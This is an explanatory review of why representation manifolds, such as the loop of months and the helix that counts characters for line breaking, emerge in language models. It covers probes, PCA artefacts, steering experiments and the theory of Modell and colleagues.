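# Why representation manifolds emerge in neural networks: what has been observed and what has been derived

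## What a representation manifold is and what would explain one

A representation manifold is a curve or surface, inside the space of a neural network's internal activity, along which the network's vectors for one graded concept lie. The standard example is the months of the year, whose vectors form a loop in calendar order in many language models. Years lie along a curve and cities on a bent sheet. These shapes appear during training without anyone designing them, in models trained only to predict text. Why training produces them, rather than a scatter of unrelated points, is a question partly for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) and partly for the mathematics of learning.

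### Activations, layers and word vectors

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly changing the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, where the loss measures the network's error on examples. The network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes on the result. The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's activation vector, or representation, of the input. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is usually large. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines models including one that returns vectors of 3,072 numbers.

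A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) describes how a model usually gets from tokens to a prediction. A lookup table, called the embedding matrix, turns each token's index number into a vector. A stack of layers then mixes in information from the surrounding text, and the vector at the last layer determines a probability for every possible next token. So "April" has one vector in the lookup table but, deeper in the network, a different vector for each sentence it appears in.

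Older models such as word2vec and GloVe consist of little more than the lookup table, which stores one vector per word. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods learn only from how often two words appear near each other. That makes them the easiest models in which to study where a manifold's shape comes from.

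### Twelve vectors and their Gram matrix

Subtracting the average of a model's twelve month vectors from each of them gives the centered vectors w₁ to w₁₂. Their Gram matrix is the 12 by 12 table of inner products, Gᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ. The squared distance between wᵢ and wⱼ is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ, so the matrix determines every length, distance and angle, and therefore the whole shape up to rotation and reflection.

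Suppose the months sat exactly on a circle of radius r, evenly spaced. Then Gᵢⱼ = r² cos(2π(i − j)/12). Each month has inner product r² with itself, about 0.87r² with its neighbours, zero with the months a quarter of a year away and −r² with the month opposite. Every row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, and a matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

Suppose instead that the model treated the months as twelve unrelated words. All the distances would be equal, and the points would form a regular simplex in eleven dimensions, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Independent random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions come close to this, so an untrained lookup table starts roughly here. The simplex's Gram matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so it is circulant too. A twelve-pointed star on which January and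 February sit far apart also has a circulant Gram matrix. Cyclic symmetry is therefore not enough to explain the loop seen in language models. The inner products also have to fall as the gap between two months widens.

Principal component analysis (PCA) turns the table into a picture. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Karkada and colleagues stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix W and factor it as W = ΦΛ^(1/2)Uᵀ, where Φ and U have orthonormal columns and Λ is diagonal. The PCA coordinates are then WU = ΦΛ^(1/2). Since the Gram matrix is WWᵀ = ΦΛΦᵀ, these coordinates are its eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of its eigenvalues. For the ideal circle, the Gram matrix has just two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to 6r². The corresponding eigenvectors can be taken as one cosine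 wave and one sine wave through the year, and plotting one against the other draws the circle.

Real models are messier, and a two-dimensional plot hides some of the detail. Modell and colleagues found that the loop of months in Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, also weaves up and down along a third component. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) usually found the circle in the second and third components of GPT-2, an older model, because the first tracked an overall intensity. PCA orders directions by variance, and the direction with the most variance isn't necessarily the interesting one.

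### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The most common idea of how networks do this is the linear representation hypothesis, under which features are directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis in its current form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The older evidence for it is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if it gives them nearly orthogonal directions and only a few are active at a time. This is called superposition. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary models that try to undo superposition by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions.

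A linear probe is a simpler tool: a linear function wᵀx + b, fitted to activation vectors x with known values of some property, that predicts the property's value. If it predicts well, later layers could extract the information with linear operations, but this doesn't show how the points are arranged. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, a 2026 paper, proves that the direction that encodes a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it out, unless both vectors have length close to one.

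A single direction works well for a property that is present or absent, or that comes in degrees, but poorly for the month of the year, because December has to be next to January. Engels and colleagues therefore allow features with several dimensions, and call one irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature because they are independent, and "breed of dog" might be reducible because only one breed applies at a time. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate determines the other up to sign.

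Modell and colleagues write the enlarged hypothesis as Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x). Ψ(x) is the representation of input x, the sum runs over the features f present in x, ρ_f(x) is the strength of the feature, and v_f(x) is a unit vector that can vary with x within the feature's own subspace. If each v_f is constant, each feature has a single fixed direction. Manifolds thus extend the linear picture, but they refute the strong version, in which every feature is a line. Lee and colleagues warn that a claim about how a network represents a feature has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset, and this applies equally to curves.

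The shape of a manifold determines what a linear probe can extract from it. If the months lie on a flat circle, every linear readout rises and falls once over the year. Such a readout can separate summer from winter, but no choice of w and b separates the odd-numbered months from the even ones, because that requires a function that changes sign twelve times. The loop has to bend into more dimensions before a linear probe can make that separation. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Modell makes this connection exact: a manifold's shape and the set of functions that can be read from it linearly are two descriptions of the same thing.

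### What "manifold" means, and what it doesn't

Modell defines a concept as a space Z of possible values, such as an interval for historical time or a circle for the time of year. A representation manifold is the image of Z under a continuous map into activation space that never sends two values to the same point. An interval gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and a rectangle gives a sheet. Any of these may twist through more dimensions than the concept has.

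In mathematics a manifold is a space that looks flat around each of its points, and some authors take this literally. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) equips the space of meanings with coordinate charts and tangent spaces. The twelve months of the year give too few points to establish that much structure. A concept with m separate values yields m separate points, as Modell and colleagues note, and Engels and colleagues' plots of the months show clusters at the corners of a dodecagon with nothing between them. The curve through the corners is an interpolation, and infinitely many curves would fit. Sometimes an experimenter can fill in the gaps with intermediate inputs. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday", the activations shifted towards Sunday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept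 Manifolds?*, concede in a footnote that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The loose usage is harmless as long as it means only that the observed points lie near a low-dimensional curve or surface, arranged along it in the right order.

The word "manifold" has two other common uses, and evidence about one use has little bearing on the others. One is the *manifold hypothesis*, the conjecture that high-dimensional data as a whole, such as all natural images or all tokens, lie near some low-dimensional surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists tokens in Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llemma 7B at which a statistical test rejects this hypothesis. The twelve months can form a neat loop even if the entire vocabulary does not form one smooth surface.

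Neuroscientists often use "manifold" to mean the cloud of responses to a single category. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe a "dog manifold" that contains the responses to dogs of every breed, size and viewing angle, and a "cat manifold" beside it. The question is then whether a flat boundary can separate the two. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) applies this usage to language models by collecting the vectors of one word across many contexts. Each month's name has such a cloud, and the representation manifold runs through the centres of the twelve clouds. Tight clouds need not lie along a curve, and could just as well sit at the corners of a simplex.

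### Inherited shapes and built shapes

Suppose a camera photographs a cup as it makes a full turn on a turntable. The pixel values change continuously and return to where they began. Every layer of an ordinary network is a continuous function, so the activations also trace a closed path, for any weights, including untrained ones. The path may cross itself, or shrink to a point if the activations don't depend on the cup's orientation, but explaining why it is closed and unbroken takes no theory of learning, because those properties come from the input. In this case, training can explain how large the loop is and how it bends.

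This argument does not help with tokens. The index numbers of "March" and "April" in the vocabulary are arbitrary labels, and the lookup table can map them to any vectors. The continuity of the later layers doesn't help either, because any assignment of vectors to twelve isolated points is continuous. Shuffling the labels also changes neither the architecture nor the distribution of the random starting weights, so before training, calendar order is no more favored than any other order of the twelve names. Whatever puts March next to April must therefore come from the training text.

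A model can also build a shape for a quantity that no single token carries. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a language model represents the number of characters in the current line of text along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. The count is graded, but the model receives only tokens and has to compute it from their lengths. The question "why a manifold?" matters most for shapes the model builds, such as this curve and the loop of months.

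### Four kinds of account

Answers to that question come in four kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A *descriptive* account gives the shape. For example, the twelve month vectors lie on a loop in calendar order. A *functional* account describes what the shape is useful for. On a loop, a model could work out "four months after January" by rotating a third of a turn. An *optimality* account shows that the shape minimises the loss. Du and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the last layer, that if the correct predictions for the months shift cyclically with the prompt, the best possible vectors have circulant Gram matrices. A *dynamical* account shows that training arrives at the shape from a typical starting point. Karkada and colleagues use the known outcome of training in word-vector models to derive the months' loop from how often pairs of months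 occur together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this derivation to other symmetries.

None of these implies the next. GPT-2 has the circle of months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 10 of 144 questions like "four months from January" correctly, when random guessing among the twelve months would average 12. GPT-2 therefore has the circle but does not use it for month arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B also represents months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it does not add modulo 12. It computes six plus August as 14, using a general mechanism for base-10 addition, and then converts 14 to February. Engels and colleagues had shown that overwriting a month's position on the circle changes the answers of the closely related Llama 3 8B, so the circle probably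 does carry the month's identity into the calculation. But it seems doubtful that the circle exists in the Llama models because they add by rotating along it.

The usefulness of a manifold doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer well over half of the weekday questions correctly, but both fail at the same sums in plain form, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. A working circular representation of remainders would help with these sums, but training evidently has not produced one or has not connected it to the task.

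A model with two weights illustrates the gap between optimality and dynamics. Let the prediction be abx, the correct answer be x, and the loss be (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 minimizes the loss, so the optimal solutions form a curve, and the starting point determines which of them gradient descent reaches, if any. From a = b = 0 it never moves, because the slope with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight. From two equal small positive values it ends at a = b = 1. From a = 2, b = 0 it ends near a = 2.06, b = 0.49, because training in very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this conservation law for networks with many layers.

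The same freedom affects the months. In the last layer, the predictions depend only on the product WH of output weights W and context vectors H. Replacing W with WA and H with A⁻¹H, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the predictions unchanged but can turn a round loop into a squashed one. Du and colleagues avoid this by capping the total size of W and of H. Their theorem therefore concerns the loss together with the caps, and someone still has to show that real training behaves as if the caps were there.

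Simon and colleagues argue that a full explanation would start from the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule, including the random initial weights. Assumptions about the trained network may help along the way, but in their view a finished theory has to derive those too. Nobody can yet do this for large language models, because the full training dynamics are, according to Du and colleagues, largely intractable with existing tools. Existing derivations therefore concern smaller models, and the case for applying them to large ones depends on comparing the predicted shapes with the observed ones.

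## What has been observed in trained models

Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with an automated test they built, which uses sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. Finding them this way rather than by eye is reassuring, because anyone who looks for a circle in thousands of dimensions has many chances to find one. Overwriting a position on the circle changed the answers to calendar questions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so later layers in both models use this part of the activations. A plot could not have shown this, since networks also carry information that has no effect on their output.

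These experiments used short, formulaic questions. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) instead examines 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text that end in the name of a weekday. Some of the resulting vectors appear to land in the gaps between the seven days. This could happen because the context moves Monday round the ring towards Tuesday, for example, or because it shifts all seven days in the same direction. To tell which, the study keeps the rest of each excerpt fixed, swaps in each of the seven days as the last word, and compares the vectors. If the conclusion in its title is right, the weekdays form separate clusters in cyclic order, and the smooth curve through them is the analyst's addition. Engels and colleagues had concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, so whether anything in the models corresponds to the arcs between the days is still disputed.

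In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed names of places and of things with known dates into Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and kept the activation vector at the last token of each name. They used separate sets of places for the world, the United States and New York City. With the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix A and the true coordinates or dates as the rows of Y, they fitted a linear probe W by minimising ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². The second term penalises large entries in W, which keeps the probe from fitting noise. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the same idea to 117 parts of the body, summarises two of Gurnee and Tegmark's checks. They compared the linear probe with a nonlinear one and concluded that the models represent location linearly. They also withheld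 whole blocks of places, so the probe had to locate places in regions from which it had no examples.

A linear probe can read dates from a model's activations even when the dates lie along a curve. Modell reanalysed Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020. His method searches for functions of the year that a linear map of the activations can predict, and checks the predictions on the half of the data not used for fitting. If the years lay on a straight line, the only such functions would be the year itself, rescaled and shifted. In Llama 2 7B he found a series of other functions, so the years lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions.

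### How a language model decides where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of fixed width, so a model predicting the next token in such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Lines in their running example are limited to 50 characters. The current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

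The model first has to count the characters in the line. The lookup table already holds information about each token's length, and attention heads add the lengths up. At each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. At the start of a line, each of them puts its weight on the previous line break. After a number of tokens that varies by head, it spreads the weight over recent tokens instead. The weight on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began. The head multiplies this number by about four, the average length of a token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of the five lies along a curve. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² (the share of variance explained)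 of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these averages, and in the first three the averages form a curve that looks like a helix. An ordinary linear probe, fitted one layer earlier, predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own could easily have led someone to conclude that the model stores the count along a single direction.

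The model also needs the width of the line. At each line break, it represents the length of the line that just ended as a position on a second curve. Certain attention heads, which the paper calls boundary heads, then compare the two quantities. A head computes a query W_Q x from the current token's vector x and a key W_K y from an earlier token's vector y, and the weight on the earlier token grows with the inner product of the query and the key.

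A simplified case shows why curvature helps here. Suppose both quantities lay on circles, with count i at angle ai and line width k at angle ak. If the head's matrices rotate the count circle by an angle aε, the inner product becomes proportional to cos(a(k − i − ε)), which peaks when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If each quantity instead lay on a straight line through the origin, the inner product would be proportional to ik, which grows with both numbers and has no peak near the boundary.

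The real heads behave much like this. Before the head applies its matrices, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards the similarity is close to 1, and the best match has shifted to counts slightly smaller than the width. A random head from the same layer shows almost no pattern.

A single boundary head gives similar output when 5 characters remain and when 17 do, so several heads with different offsets work together. Their summed output traces a two-dimensional curve with the remaining distances evenly spaced along it. The model then compares that distance with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, the vectors for the two quantities lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so their sum keeps the two values distinct and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary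 has an AUC of 0.91, meaning that, given one token followed by a line break and one that isn't, it ranks the two correctly 91% of the time.

Interventions support several of these steps. Removing the count's subspace from an early layer does much more damage than removing a random subspace of the same size, and almost all of the damage occurs at tokens just before a line break. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count changes whether the model predicts a line break.

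The most persuasive test uses a side effect of the mechanism. The counting heads also respond to the string "@@", which marks a place in listings of code changes where a count might sensibly restart. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum sentence without changing the length of the line. Some of the heads' attention shifted to the "@@", and the predicted probability of a line break fell sharply. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most left the line break as the top prediction, and the most disruptive ones mostly looked like code or delimiters. This result would be hard to guess from a picture of the helix. The account still doesn't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line-width limit.

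### Moving along the curve and cutting across it

Substituting the average vector for a different day tests only the seven points on the weekday circle, not the path between them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they moved the activation in 50 steps from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, either along the first curve or in a straight line.

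Along the curve, the model's most likely answer changes from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. On the straight path, probability tends to jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words become more likely than any day of the week. The paper also reports the reverse experiment, which started from a path along the curve of outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked how closely those activations followed the original activation curve.

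| Task | Correlation with distances between outputs: along the curve / straight | Departure from natural outputs: along the curve / straight | Match to the activation curve (R²): reverse search / straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

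Some of this success follows from the design. The curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average vectors for Wednesday and Thursday, and inserting the average vector for Wednesday ought to produce the answer "Wednesday". A curve drawn through the same seven points in alphabetical order would presumably make the model give the days in alphabetical order, so the orderly sequence of answers is weak evidence that the model follows a curve. The reverse search is better evidence because it doesn't use the activation curve, although it is limited to the principal components used to fit that curve. It roughly recovers the curve for weekdays, months and letters, but does much worse for ages.

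Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the analysis on a small video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill, and again found a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves. But they computed this model's "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

### A comparison that needs only one direction

To break lines, a model compares two quantities, using a mechanism that depends on curvature. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found no such dependence in a simpler comparison. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, for the larger of two two-digit numbers, which it gets right for every pair. The activations for the numbers lie along a visible curve, and they tested whether the model's comparison uses the curve or only a single direction through it.

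Their interventions combine two runs of the model. Suppose the first prompt contains 99 and 61, and the second 12 and 61. During the second run, they take the activation x at the first number and replace its component along one unit vector u with the component from the first run, x_clean:

x′ = x + u uᵀ(x_clean − x).

The patch leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged, including most of the curve. The model now answers "12" because the patch makes it treat the first number as the larger one, and it then copies the number actually in that position. The patch had this effect on 94% of examples not used to find u.

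Much of the rest of the mechanism is linear. The first number's coordinate along u increases monotonically but nonlinearly with its size. An attention head in layer 14 copies this value to the position of the second number, where it lies along a direction v₁ that is almost perpendicular to v₂, the direction for the second number's own size. The sum v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂) places each pair of numbers in a plane, where a straight line separates the pairs with y₁ > y₂ from the rest. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 do much of the comparing. Those in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, and those in layer 15 combine the results into a signal for which number is larger. With three numbers, the model does something similar and also records at each new number whether it is the largest so far.

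Hindupur and colleagues show that changing one direction is sufficient to change the answer, but they do not claim that the model would fail without it, and they restrict the conclusion to ordered, non-periodic concepts. They found this direction, u, by training it to change the answer, a method that can exploit shortcuts. The numbers in their intervention experiments always differed by more than ten, so the experiments do not show whether one direction is enough to tell 57 from 58. Line breaking needs accuracy to within a few characters over a range of about 150. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line cannot easily provide that accuracy, because the vectors at one end would have to be far longer than those at the other.

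The two studies are compatible, and together they make it harder to explain a manifold by its usefulness. Qwen's representations of numbers lie on a curve, but one task that uses numbers seems to need only one direction through it. Any functional reason for the other dimensions has to come from other tasks.

### What changes during training

These observations all come from finished models, but the developers of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models, also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used these checkpoints to follow the activations at the last layer. At each one, they collected vectors for many pieces of text, found the share pᵢ of the variance along each principal component, and computed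 the effective dimension exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The effective dimension is 2 for the ideal circle of months, where two components each hold half the variance, and 11 for twelve unrelated words at the corners of a simplex.

The loss falls almost steadily during training, while the effective dimension falls, rises, and falls again. In a short first phase, while the step size is still increasing, the vectors collapse onto a few directions and the model produces repetitive text. In the second phase, the effective dimension grows two- to threefold, and the model's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. In the third, variance concentrates again along the leading directions, while the model improves on questions that depend on longer stretches of context. Li and colleagues found this order in both families and at several sizes. They also found signs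 that OLMo-2 7B goes through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

These numbers describe all the activations together. Like the test that rejects the manifold hypothesis for whole vocabularies, they provide little evidence about any single concept. The loop of months could form in any of the three phases without visibly changing the effective dimension measured across thousands of unrelated texts.

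Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, tracked individual concepts. They collected the vectors of examples that show a concept, such as images containing stripes, and enclosed them in a cone around their average direction a, cut off at a minimum and a maximum length. The cone's width is the largest value of 1 − cos(x, a) over the example vectors x. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from scratch and refitted the cones during training. The cones widened in the early and middle layers, but in the final layer their width shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28.

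Later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, changed far less. When Tang and colleagues used it to train a small language model on school mathematics problems, most concepts barely moved. A few tightened. For example, the cone for "minute" narrowed from 0.711 to 0.594 in one late layer.

The cones are a crude measure. Their width depends on the most extreme example, so one outlier can set it. For visual concepts in published models, cones scored between 0.50 and 0.55 at separating members from non-members, where 0.5 means that a cone contains both equally often. A cone measures a category's cloud, which neuroscientists call a "manifold", so its width doesn't show how the centres of different clouds are arranged. Neither checkpoint study shows when a curve such as the loop of months appears, or whether it appears gradually.

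### Sine waves from any smooth sequence

PCA produces a loop or a wavy curve from almost any sequence in which neighbouring items resemble each other, so such a shape in a plot is not by itself strong evidence of an intricate mechanism.

In language models, the years of the twentieth century form a U shape. A random walk with independent steps in a space with thousands of dimensions forms one too. If t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, the kth principal component of the centred path is very nearly cos(πkt). It holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, a plot of the first component against the second is a parabola, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect. A plot of the second component against the third is even more misleading, because the curve crosses itself and encloses a loop,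 although the walk never returns to its starting point.

For concepts that really are cyclic, the argument is shorter. Every symmetric circulant Gram matrix has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors, even if the points don't form an ideal circle. When similarity falls off smoothly with distance around the cycle, the slowest waves usually have the largest eigenvalues, so plotting the first two components gives a circle.

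Ripples have a similar origin. Gurnee and colleagues construct 150 vectors around a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest, and keep only the top five principal components. After this reduction, vectors a moderate distance apart have negative similarity, vectors further apart have positive similarity again, and the curve ripples when plotted in three dimensions. Claude's limited width may have the same effect as discarding components.

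PCA can't produce the calendar order, though. The order is absent before training, so its presence in a trained model is a real finding. Because of the artefact, the circle and the sine waves add little to the statement that similarity falls as the gap between two months grows, with December counted as close to January. That closeness is better checked in the full space than in a plot. December and January would be neighbours on a true loop, but the two ends of a random walk are its furthest points apart, because squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps.

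The directions with the most variance may matter little to what a model does. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten principal directions from the last layer of OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 0.97, but it fell to 0.155 when they kept only those ten.

### Controls

Supervised methods such as probes avoid the problem with PCA, but they can overfit. A linear map from thousands of dimensions can send twelve vectors in general position to any twelve points in the plane, including a circle with the months in alphabetical order. So if each month has only one vector and the probe is trained on all twelve, a perfect fit is no evidence that the model represents the months in a circle. Shuffling the labels reveals this problem, because the probe fits the shuffled months just as well.

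Testing a probe on examples it has not seen is a stronger check. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to compare candidate shapes, such as a line, a circle or a set of equidistant clusters. For each shape, it defines the ideal distances d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between values of the concept, fits a linear map W that makes ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ match them, and measures the error on held-out activations. In three families of language models, calendar dates fit a circle, while other time concepts fit lines or clusters better. The scores of different shapes are often close, so the paper adds significance tests. Holding out whole values is a stricter test. For example, a probe for dates could train on every decade except the 1970s and then have to place the 1970s between the 1960s and the 1980s. Gurnee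 and Tegmark applied the same principle by withholding blocks of places, but this is hard to do for a concept with only seven or twelve values.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy is most informative for quantities that build up along the text, such as the character count. Attention in an untrained model already averages over the preceding tokens, so its activations may drift smoothly as a line gets longer. Only the part of the curve that goes beyond this drift needs to be explained by training.

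Interventions need a baseline too, because a large enough disturbance anywhere will harm a model. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspaces containing the manifolds they had identified. This made the models reason worse, while equal noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect.

An intervention that passes this test shows that the later layers of the trained network depend on the shape, but not whether the shape or the dependence came first. The statistics of the training text may have arranged the months in a loop, which later layers then learned to use. Or the loop may have formed because it helped the network answer calendar questions. Either history could produce the same weights, in which case no experiment on those weights could tell the two apart.

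In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt listing the words along a walk between neighbouring points. The model's activations for the words formed the same grid. That arrangement existed only in the prompt, so the model cannot have learned it directly from the training text, although training must have produced whatever procedure builds it. To find out how the data, the loss or the architecture affects a shape, researchers have to either change one of them and train again or derive the shape mathematically.

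## Theories that assume a match between concepts and representations

Modell and colleagues assume that a trained network matches the values of a concept to vectors in an orderly way, and they derive mathematically what the manifold must then be like. Their derivation does not include the training data, the loss or gradient descent. It still deserves a close look because they state explicitly what most researchers assume when they draw a curve through a cloud of activations.

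### A concept as a set with distances

Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a metric space, a set Z of values with a distance d(z, z′) between any two of them. The distance is zero only between a value and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance through a third value. A property that is either present or absent is a set with one value. A hierarchy is a set whose distances are measured along the branches of a tree. The years of the twentieth century form the interval from 1900 to 1999, with the number of years between them as the distance. The days of the year form a circle, on which 31 December is one day from 1 January.

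Hypothesis 1, continuous correspondence, assumes that the network's vector for the feature, scaled to length one, depends only on the feature's value z, through a continuous one-to-one map φ. If the set of possible values Z is also compact (roughly, closed and bounded), then the inverse map is continuous too, by a standard theorem. The manifold therefore has the same topology as the concept. For example, if the concept arranges days in a circle, the manifold is a closed loop.

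This explains little about why the days of the year form a loop, because the loop follows from continuity, which is assumed. For words, continuity is also what most needs explaining. Taken literally, the assumption is also too weak for the months. There are only twelve separate values, so continuity rules nothing out, and the month vectors satisfy Hypothesis 1 as long as they are all different. They could sit at the corners of a simplex or form a loop in alphabetical order. The hypothesis excludes these arrangements only if the concept has a continuum of values, or if we add a rule about how close the vectors for neighbouring values have to be.

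Hypothesis 2 is a rule of this kind. For values no further apart than some small ε, it makes the cosine similarity of the two vectors a function of distance alone:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²), with g′(0) < 0.

The function g has two continuous derivatives, equals 1 at zero and falls from there. It can otherwise take almost any form, but it must be the same everywhere along the concept, so if the vectors for 1910 and 1911 have a similarity of 0.98, the vectors for 1990 and 1991 do too.

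### What the theorem proves

Let η be a path through the concept, such as the stretch from 1920 to 1950, and let γ be the corresponding path on the manifold. With L for length, Modell and colleagues' Theorem 1 is

L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) L(η).

A single constant converts distances within the concept into distances along the manifold, as the scale of a map converts kilometres into centimetres.

The proof cuts the path into many short steps. Two unit vectors u and v satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so a step of size d in the concept covers a squared distance of 2(g(0) − g(d²)) in activation space. For small d this is close to −2g′(0)d², so the step's length is √(−2g′(0)) d, with an error of order d². With n equal steps, each error is of order 1/n² and their sum is of order 1/n, which vanishes as n grows. The sum of the steps approaches the length of the path.

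The result is easy to check when the days of the year form a perfect circle. Two days that are d days apart have similarity cos(2πd/365), so the constant is 2π/365 and the whole year has length 2π, the circumference of a unit circle.

The theorem determines lengths along the manifold but not its shape in space. Suppose the network adds a second circle in two further dimensions, which the vector goes round five times a year, and gives the two circles equal weight. The similarity becomes the average of cos(2πd/365) and cos(10πd/365). Both hypotheses still hold, so the theorem allows this loop as well as the round one. The new loop still closes, but it is √13, or about 3.6, times as long and winds through four dimensions.

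The theorem also requires g to be smooth. In a random walk through many dimensions, squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so similarity falls in proportion to d instead of d². Then g has an infinite slope at zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The length of such a path grows without limit as the steps get smaller, because each halving of the interval between steps multiplies the measured length by √2. Hypothesis 2 thus assumes that the manifold is smooth, which a theory of its origin ought to explain.

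Modell and colleagues thus prove that the topology and the relative lengths follow from the two hypotheses. They assume the set of values, the distance between them, the continuity of the map and the uniform way in which similarity falls. These are all properties of a network that has finished training, so the paper's account is precise but descriptive, despite the word "origins" in its title.

### Choosing the distance afterwards

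Modell and colleagues tested the hypotheses on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and on dates and colour names in an OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into one vector. For the years, they used the sparse autoencoder from Engels and colleagues to isolate the relevant part of the activations. They linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links from the average vector for 1900. The order of these distances matched calendar order with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation of over 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The Kendall figure means roughly 98 or 99 of every 100 pairs were in the right order.

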